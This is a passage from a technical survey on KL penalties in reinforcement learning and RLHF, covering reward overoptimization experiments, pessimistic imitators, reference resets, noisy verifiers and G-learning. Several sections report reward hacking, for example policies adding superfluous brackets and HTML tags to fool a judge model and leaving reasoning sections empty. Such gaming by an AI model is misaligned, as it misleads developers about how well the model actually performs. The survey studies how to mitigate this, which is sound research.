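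In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, where a small change fools a classifier. The reader suggested requiring text to look normal both token by token and when summarized, since a summary of a conversation full of silence would probably look strange.

### Pessimistic imitators

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator instead, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions. The pessimistic version keeps only the models with enough posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if two models remain, they might give action A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and action B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator would then choose A with probability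 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and would ask a human to choose the remaining 0.3 of the time.

If the true model of the humans is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the humans do. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least its KL divergence from the humans, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator assigns probability zero to any action the humans would never take, so no finite KL budget allows a policy to take it. Keeping enough models ensures, with any chosen probability below one, that the true model is among them.

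The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rare, but the total can still be large. For example, an agent that asks with probability 1/√t at step t meets this condition and would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for language models. An ensemble might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think it covers all the relevant possibilities.

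A commenter on the same forum page objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another reader, replying to a related point, said that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. In such cases, reward gives useful information about behavior too unfamiliar to learn by imitation, and a strict prior over actions discards that information. Cohen and his coauthors accept that their method would limit superhuman performance.

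*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a prior over rewards instead of a KL penalty. The agent maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Experience makes very low rewards seem unlikely in familiar situations, but after a new event the prior still gives substantial weight to a large loss. If the expected value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The agent's caution comes from its prior over rewards, and the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty has no such prior.

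Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event with a short description unless a mentor has caused it first. When the mentors themselves have short descriptions, the agent never takes an action that all of them would avoid, much like the guarantee for the pessimistic imitator. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor while handing over control less and less often.

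The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. The agent is as uncomputable as the ideal imitator. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot be the first to reach a simple, beneficial outcome that its mentors cannot achieve.

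## What happens in training when the penalty is varied?

Varying the penalty's weight, β, can show whether the penalty corrects reward error or only limits how far training goes. If it corrects error, a penalized policy should earn a higher true reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence from the reference. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found no such gain. Some later experiments found a benefit, most clearly where the reward was easy to exploit. Many developers who train on answers that can be checked automatically have dropped the penalty.

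### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized policies against each proxy.

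They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n sampling). Either way, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, its gain over the initial policy closely followed

d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, and d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several. They chose the one for best-of-n using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

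In reinforcement learning, *a* was about the same for every proxy reward model, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model got larger. A policy could therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold reward began to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mainly to errors on responses unlike the reward model's training data, because independent noise of the kind they analyzed would not make the gold reward fall.

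The gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) in reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) in best-of-n sampling. The table gives the gain at other distances as a share of the gain at the peak, calculated from the formulas. These shares are the same for any a and b.

| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
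| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 8 | −11% | −234% |

In reinforcement learning, a policy whose KL is half or twice the best value loses less than a tenth of the gain, but one whose KL is eight times the best value ends up worse than it started. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the best KL and the safe limit differ between the two methods.

### The penalty as early stopping

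Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. A stronger penalty made a run level off at a smaller KL, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping an unpenalized run early would.

An idealized training rule shows why a KL penalty and early stopping can produce the same policy. Suppose the log-probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its score minus the policy's current average score. After time t, the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(t·r̂(y)), which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/t. Unpenalized training therefore passes through the optimum for every β in turn, so choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop. Real training only approximates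 this rule, so the equivalence need not hold exactly.

The result is compatible with shrinkage of equally noisy scores, since a common λ, like the penalty, changes only the stopping point. Shrinkage of unequally noisy scores should raise the gold reward at a given KL, but the penalty did not raise it. The additional proxy reward also suggests that the penalty did not improve what training selected. In the normal model, a share λ of any additional proxy reward is true reward, but in this experiment that share was too small to measure.

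Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, most of which they left at their defaults. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL even at β = 0. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they do not know why. Lambert contradicts their finding in *Over Optimization*, stating that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but he cites no experiment.

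If the gold reward depends only on KL, developers can set a target KL instead of choosing β. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a controller, which the RLHF Book describes. At each step, the controller computes how far the measured KL is above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, capped at 20% either way. It then multiplies β by one plus a tenth of that fraction, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Developers have since mostly gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

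### Discounting unreliable scores

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked at about 100 nats and then declined. By the end of training, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above human-written ones 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% before training.

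Their own method adds a reliability check to the penalty. The underlying algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each response's score to the other side of the average. If a small change is enough, the response gets less weight, and the least reliable responses get a negative weight. At β = 0.01, adding the check raised the final win rate to 60.0%. The final gold reward was also higher than the baseline's peak, so stopping the baseline early would not have matched it.

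This method discounts unreliable scores more than reliable ones, which no single β can do. But it did not replace the penalty, since the gold reward still collapsed at β = 0.001.

The baseline's penalty may have been too weak, however. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used the same task, policy size and gold model. They tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 and reached 62.2% with a fixed penalty alone. The two setups differ in other ways, but a stronger penalty might have produced much of the improvement that Ono and colleagues report.

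### Moving the reference during training

Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference after a set number of steps, usually 200. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities from the previous round by exp(r̂/β). After i rounds, the policy is the tilted policy for the original reference with coefficient β/i, so in theory resets should have the same effect as a weaker fixed penalty.

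In practice, they usually did better. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also compared a fixed β of 0.06 with reference resets at β = 0.3, at a point in training where theory predicts the same policy for both. The proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. They then kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which has the same theoretical optimum. This did better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. The true reward therefore depends on more than the optimum, because training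 does not reach it exactly and the way the penalty is applied along the way affects the final policy.

Their explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters barely change the proxy reward. In each round, after the proxy reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. If the true reward varies smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak in the proxy reward must be an error. Their proof that flatness and accuracy are connected assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, so the support for language models is experimental. They acknowledge that a reward model could still be wrong over a flat region.

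Gradient regularization steers training toward flat regions directly, by penalizing the squared size of the gradient instead of the KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues tested it with Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final judgments. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
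|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the training runs in this table used early stopping, and adding the KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop training early. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the best of two to five values of β for each model. The comparison also doesn't show whether the penalty helped by reducing reward error or by making training steadier.

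### New labels between rounds

Developers can also correct the reward model itself by labeling the new policy's responses, retraining the reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of k such rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance d. The gold reward becomes

d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

At the best distance, this gain is k times the best gain from one round. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when k is large.

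In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and an almost negligible β of 0.0001. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, though most of the improvement had come by the third. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, but some overoptimization remained whatever they tried.

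The best results also came from restarting each round from the initial policy, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new.

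Reference resets also continue training from the last policy, and with them continuing helped. A likely reason is that Ackermann and colleagues used a β of at least 0.2 within each round, at least 2,000 times Wolf and colleagues' value, though the scores may be on different scales. Their policies had probably deteriorated less by the time the next round began.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

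DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two variants, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As β fell and KL grew, win rates rose and then declined. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

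Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so these data do not show that the formula's logarithmic term is needed.

With DPO, the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The difference makes sense because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a less accurate reward.

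Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each DPO policy's implicit reward predicted preferences, and found that this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. Developers therefore can't use that accuracy to choose β and have to evaluate the policy's own output.

### Training with β = 0

Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which leaves less reward error to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other from a small language model that graded the response with access to the correct answer. Both also included points for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems, averaged over three runs for the smaller Qwen model.

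| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| β = 0 | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When the rule provided the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. Training on the judge's reward without the penalty nearly destroyed the larger model's accuracy, and the penalty prevented this. Without the penalty, policies learned to add superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. Even with the penalty, the judge-trained models were far less accurate than the rule-trained ones, so the penalty reduced the damage from a bad reward but did not eliminate it. β was not tuned in this experiment, so another value might have done better.

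Several large training projects have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, and the RLHF Book adds Kimi K3 and GLM-5, whose developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". The two sources disagree about Kimi K2. The book also shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no penalty (β = 0). The reward climbed over about a million attempts, while KL rose at first and then fluctuated.

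A fixed reference can also hinder long training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an ablation in which a KL penalty was added during the second stage of training a reasoning model. The penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference so strongly that the KL divergence between them fell rapidly toward zero.

Automatic checks have errors too, but developers can often repair them. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to carry out command-line tasks, with automatic tests supplying the reward. A language model reviewed the generated tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. The same model then repaired the tasks in another pass. A 9-billion-parameter agent solved 65.6% of one benchmark when trained on the repaired tasks, up from 59.8% when trained on the originals. According to the RLHF Book, the project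 also tried a small KL penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves the penalty out (β = 0).

### Stability, variety and retained skills

In some recent experiments with checkable rewards, a penalty still helped, but for reasons other than reward error. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma model to write database queries. Without a penalty (β = 0), the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. A small early penalty that later decayed kept the policy exploring and let accuracy rise further. The penalty helped the policy find good answers, which would be useful even with a perfect reward.

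In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and a β of 0.0001 prevented it. A penalty that small can do little to offset errors in the reward. The model also learned to leave its reasoning section empty while keeping the required format. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model produced extra empty sections. They concluded that they needed better reward functions.

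Developers can also make training stable without a reference policy. Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after 300 steps, partly because the software generating the responses and the software updating the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Higher numerical precision and more samples per task helped, and more reliable infrastructure alone could extend smooth training to 1,000 steps. Their algorithm also ignores tokens for which the two sets of probabilities differ too much. This limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the data, not from the original model.

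Retaining old skills is another reason to stay close to the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective at β = 0 does not include the original model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting. The training method may still provide some protection. The RLHF Book describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy because it trains on the model's own samples. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL therefore seems to track lost skills closely, which supports counting them in β₀.

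KL is less informative about reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. A KL penalty limits how much the probability of these wrong answers can change. If the reference policy rarely produces them and KL stays small, they remain rare. But the penalty depends only on the two policies, not on which accepted answers are correct, so it cannot direct training toward the correct ones.

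## How strong should the penalty be as reward noise grows?

How much β should rise when a reward model is noisier than expected depends on the argument for the penalty. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the recommended β may double, quadruple, or rise by an amount that depends on how much the true rewards vary. These arguments all concern errors that stay the same each time a given response is scored. If an automatic checker instead makes new random mistakes each time it grades, more noise can justify a weaker penalty.

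### Four formulas for β

| Argument | β | Main assumptions | Effect of doubling σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | β₀·(1 + σ²/τ²) | Normal true rewards and errors, equal noise on all responses, β₀ above zero | 1.6 times from σ = τ/2, 2.5 times from σ = τ, never more than 4 times |
| Worst-case bound | σ/√(2·KL) | Sub-Gaussian errors, KL held fixed | 2 times |
| Opinion pooling | (μ₀/μ_r)·(σ_r²/σ₀²) | Reference policy favors right answers, independent normal leads | 4 times |
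| χ² guarantee | √(M/C(π*)) | χ² penalty in place of KL, fixed comparison policy π* | 2 times |

Here σ and τ are the standard deviations of the reward error and the true reward. In the pooling formula, μ₀ and μ_r are the right answer's average leads under the reference policy and the reward model, and σ₀ and σ_r are the standard deviations of those leads. M is the reward model's mean squared error on samples from the reference policy, and C(π*) is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy.

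The formulas disagree because they serve different purposes. Shrinkage gives the policy that maximizes expected true reward minus β₀ per nat of divergence. For a given policy, the worst-case formula finds the β that gives the tightest upper bound on its overestimated reward. Pooling weighs the reward model's ranking against the reference policy's. The χ² formula minimizes an upper bound on the shortfall from a chosen comparison policy.

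When there is no noise, shrinkage leaves β at β₀, because the designer still has other reasons to stay close to the reference policy. The other three formulas give zero because they depend only on reward error.

The factor of four for pooling assumes that all the variation in the reward model's lead is noise. Some of that variation usually comes from real differences between questions, because the right answer is more obviously better on some than on others. If these differences make up half the variance, doubling the noise multiplies β by 2.5 instead of 4.

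The formulas also differ in how much β falls as more labels are collected. Four times as many labels halve the random part of the error. This halves β under the worst-case and χ² formulas, matching the 1/√n rate at which the χ² guarantee improves. Under the shrinkage formula, it cuts the part of β above β₀ to a quarter of its size. None of these reductions apply to systematic errors.

### G-learning

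Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used a KL penalty specifically to reduce the optimizer's curse. They modified Q-learning, a standard algorithm for tasks with many steps. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves this estimate toward

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

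the reward just received plus the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

Taking the maximum introduces the optimizer's curse, and the resulting overestimate spreads because the estimate for one state enters the estimates for the states that lead to it. A clearly bad action can look good if it leads to overestimated states.

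Fox and colleagues minimize costs and write the penalty's weight as 1/β. Converted to rewards and a penalty coefficient β, their update is

G(s, a) ← (1 − α)·G(s, a) + α·[r + γ·β·ln Σ π₀(a′|s′)·exp(G(s′, a′)/β)],

where α is the learning rate, π₀ is a simple prior policy and the sum runs over the next actions a′. The expression after γ replaces the maximum. It equals β·ln Z, the highest value of the penalized objective that any policy can reach in the next state. As β approaches zero, it becomes the maximum, and the algorithm becomes Q-learning. When β is very large, it becomes the average value under the prior policy.

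Suppose the next state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ = 1. The maximum estimate averages 1.54, while the soft value with a uniform prior averages at most σ²/(2β), or 0.5 at β = 1. But the soft value also understates real differences between actions. If one action is worth 1, the other nine are worth 0, and there is no noise, the soft value at β = 1 is 0.16, while the maximum is 1.

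Fox and colleagues argue that, starting from unbiased estimates, some β keeps the update unbiased. An update with no penalty is too high on average, and an update toward the prior's average is too low. The result changes continuously with β, so a coefficient in between must give an unbiased update. The proof doesn't give a method for finding it.

We can calculate the unbiased coefficient in a simple case. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0 and a uniform prior, and the estimated lead of the better action is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If this error is at most 1, the estimates never rank the worse action higher, and the unbiased coefficient is zero. The coefficient is 0.96 for an error of 2 and 4.04 for an error of 4. When the noise is large compared with the true difference, the coefficient grows roughly in proportion to the noise variance, much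 as in the shrinkage formula.

The penalty should fade as the agent's estimates improve with experience. Fox and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 1/(k·t), where t is the number of updates and k is a constant. The variance of an average of t independent samples also falls as 1/t, so this schedule keeps the penalty roughly proportional to the noise variance. They also tried making the penalty proportional to a running average of the difference between each estimate and its update target, with similar results. The penalty must eventually vanish because, with a fixed β, the algorithm converges to the solution of the penalized problem instead of the original one.

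They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a goal, where the agent sometimes slid to a neighboring square when it moved. For each version of the task, they tried five values of k in preliminary runs and kept the one with the lowest cost. The last column gives the penalty coefficient that this k produces after 100,000 updates.

| Cost of each step | Best k | β after 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
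| Always 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Mean between 1 and 3, standard deviation 4 | 0.00005 | 0.2 |

The best penalty was stronger when the costs were noisier. Doubling the standard deviation of the costs from 2 to 4 doubled the best penalty, but five candidate values are too few to tell a factor of two from a factor of four, and the average costs changed as well. Factors other than noise also mattered. In a separate task with fixed costs, where the agent had to walk past a cliff, the best k was only 0.000001, which means a far stronger penalty.

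Fox and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 250,000 updates each and plotted the bias of the value estimates, their average absolute error, and the cost of following the learned policy. On both grids with noisy costs, G-learning did better on all three measures than Q-learning and three other algorithms, including Double Q-learning, which was designed to remove the same bias. An agent that always averaged over the prior policy also beat Q-learning at first, but later fell behind because it was learning the value of moving at random.

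The penalty worked here even though the prior was uniform and contained no information about good actions. It helped because it changed the value estimates. An estimate that is too high by chance raises a soft average less than it raises a maximum, so less of its error reaches other states. In RLHF, by contrast, the penalty doesn't change the reward model's scores.

In Q-learning, as with the learner in Ji and colleagues' study, acting on overestimates exposes them, so the penalty only has to limit the harm they do until then. But with a fixed reward model, relaxing the penalty over time would make the errors easier to exploit.

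### Random mistakes and fixed errors

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors may have begun as random disagreement among annotators, but after training they are consistent for particular responses, and a policy can learn which responses those are. Some automatic checkers instead make a new random mistake each time they grade. If these mistakes average zero for every response, the expected score equals the true reward, so the penalized objective is the same as with a perfect checker. The best β is then β₀, however large the noise is. The noise makes training slower and less steady, but more samples can fix this.

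*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that pass or fail each response. J is the rate at which a checker passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, one that guesses has J = 0, and one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. The paper's model of training predicts that, without a KL penalty, wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and take over if J is negative, and that the size of J affects only how fast this happens.

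In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write Python programs, with some of the test results randomly reversed. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
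| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped even when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, but a small negative J ruined the model. These results support the prediction about direction. The runs ended after two passes through the data, when accuracy still differed between noise levels, so they don't show that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy.

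Here β should fall as noise grows, contrary to all four formulas. On average, a right answer scores J points more than a wrong one, compared with one point more under a perfect checker. Tilting by these average scores at coefficient β gives the same policy as tilting by the true reward at β/J. To get the policy that a perfect checker would produce at β₀, a designer should therefore train at J·β₀, which is half of β₀ when J is 0.5. Leaving β unchanged would hold the policy too close to the reference. Many training algorithms also divide the scores by their standard deviation, which changes the exact factor.

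### Does the penalty change how much noise training can tolerate?

Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without a KL penalty but analyzed its effect mathematically. With a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a stable level between 0% and 100% instead of going to either extreme. This level is below the reference policy's share when J is positive, equal to it when J is zero, and above it when J is negative. The table shows the same pattern in calculations for the tilted policy, using a reference policy that answers wrongly 20% of the time.

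| β | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 | J = 0 | J = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 12.1% | 20% | 23.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 20% | 40.5% |
| 0.05 | Below 0.01% | 0.06% | 20% | 64.9% |

When a reward is worse than chance, as with a checker whose J is negative, the penalty can at most make it harmless. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for stability, not as a substitute for a better checker.

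Mistakes in the answer key are harder to average out than random grading mistakes. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a set of math problems in which a share ρ are labeled with a wrong answer. Training on the correctly labeled problems also pushes the model toward right answers on the mislabeled ones. Let g be the average strength of this push, and h the average strength of the push toward the wrong labels. Right answers gain on wrong ones when (1 − ρ)·g is greater than ρ·h, which means the share of wrong labels must be below g/(g + h). This threshold is one half when the two pushes are equal.

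Yang and colleagues also derive a critical share for training with a KL penalty:

(g − β·Δ)/(g + h),

where Δ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the right answer is than the wrong one under the reference policy. According to this formula, a reference policy that favors right answers makes training less tolerant of wrong labels. That cannot be correct, since the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference.

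The derivation leaves out the policy's current log ratio, L. The pull of the penalty is −β·(L − Δ), which is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same. Rad and colleagues' equation includes this difference. With the correction, L settles at the level where the pull balances the pushes from the labels, and the right answer stays more probable than the wrong one as long as ρ is below

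(g + β·Δ)/(g + h).

Suppose g and h are both 1, β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives the right answer four times the probability of the wrong one. The critical share then rises from 0.50 to 0.57, while the published formula would lower it to 0.43. The penalty changes how many wrong labels it takes for wrong answers to overtake right ones, but not which way training moves at first. It helps only if the reference policy already favors the right answers.

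Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of wrong label on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 800 training problems and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Unreachable labels were strings the model was unlikely ever to write, while reachable labels were wrong answers it had produced. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

| Share of wrong labels | Unreachable | Reachable |
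|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

A reachable wrong label rewards a specific mistake, while an unreachable one gives training nothing to reinforce because every attempt fails. Training still improved the model when 70% of the labels were wrong but reachable, and made it worse only at 90%. A KL coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent that decline. Yang and colleagues tested no other values, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it.

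Correcting the labels during training helped more reliably. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose about as fast on mislabeled problems as on correctly labeled ones, and the two groups diverged only later. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced a label with the model's most common answer once that answer had been stable and its share of the model's answers had been growing. When half the labels were reachable wrong answers, this raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. The late divergence also suggests that stopping early, or using an equivalent KL penalty, would avoid some of the harm from wrong labels.

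### Noisy rewards in logged data

In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) varied reward noise while training recommendation policies on logged data, with catalogs of 60,000 to a million items. The original reward was 1 if the user had chosen the recommended item and 0 otherwise. They replaced it with a fixed value of either 0 or 0.5, with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

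One of their methods is KL-regularized. It imitates the logged recommendations, weighting each by exp(reward/β). With unlimited data, its policy is proportional to π₀(y)·E[exp(r/β)], the optimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for uncertain rewards. A competing method uses the reward divided by the item's logging probability, with a floor on that probability. The two methods performed about equally well when the replacement value was 0, but the KL-regularized method began to outperform the other as both the noise and the replacement value increased.

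The reward formula may explain why. At a noise level of 0.3 with a replacement value of 0.5, the average reward is 0.85 for a relevant item and 0.15 for an irrelevant one, a ratio of 5.7. Exponential weights with β = 0.1 raise the ratio to about 340, so the method still separates relevant items sharply from irrelevant ones. With β = 1 the ratio is only 2.0, lower than the ratio of the plain rewards.

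If this explanation is right, the method improved relative to the others because its penalty was weak enough to exaggerate differences in reward. On average, the noise also did not make any irrelevant item look better than a relevant one, so there was no systematic error to exploit. Aouali and Sakhi compared methods but did not report the best β at each noise level. Their result therefore supports using this objective with noisy logs, but does not show that noisier rewards need a stronger penalty.

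### Choosing β without knowing the noise

Developers rarely know σ or τ. They can instead use a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, which adjusts β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Noisier scores vary more and would move the policy further at the same β, so the controller raises β without needing a measurement of the noise.

In the normal model, the response is in the right direction but too small. Suppose τ is 1, β₀ is 0.5, and the developer has chosen the best settings for σ = 1, which are β = 1 and a divergence of 1 nat. The noise then doubles to σ = 2. The table uses the model's formulas to compare three ways to respond.

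| Response | β | KL (nats) | True gain − 0.5·KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep β fixed | 1 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Keep KL fixed | 1.58 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Use the shrinkage formula | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The controller avoids most of the loss from keeping β fixed. To avoid the rest, the developer would also have to lower the target divergence. The best divergence is λ times its noise-free value, so here it falls from 1 nat to 0.4.

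A fixed KL target is exactly right for a checker that makes random mistakes. The ideal policy and its divergence from the reference policy are the same as with a perfect checker, and the controller lowers β to J·β₀ without anyone measuring J. However, the controller cannot distinguish random mistakes from fixed errors, so the developer still has to know which kind the reward contains.

A KL coefficient that works well for one pair of models may be wrong for another, even if the noise is the same. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model by reinforcement learning, then use the change in its log-probabilities as the reward for a larger model. If the small model reached the optimal policy for its KL-penalized objective, this change equals its original reward divided by its KL coefficient, plus a constant for each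 prompt. A small model trained at β = 0.01 therefore gives rewards ten times as large as one trained at β = 0.1, and the larger model needs ten times the coefficient to reach the same policy.

The small model's coefficient cannot be recovered from its weights before and after training, so Feng and colleagues argue that no single value chosen in advance can suit every pair of models. Their controller raises the larger model's coefficient by 1% when the average reward on its current text is positive and lowers it by 1% when it is negative, within a range of 0.5 to 2.5. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 48.3% to 58.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The controller adjusts for the scale of the reward but does not correct its errors, so the larger model still earns too high a reward for any response that the small model learned to overrate.

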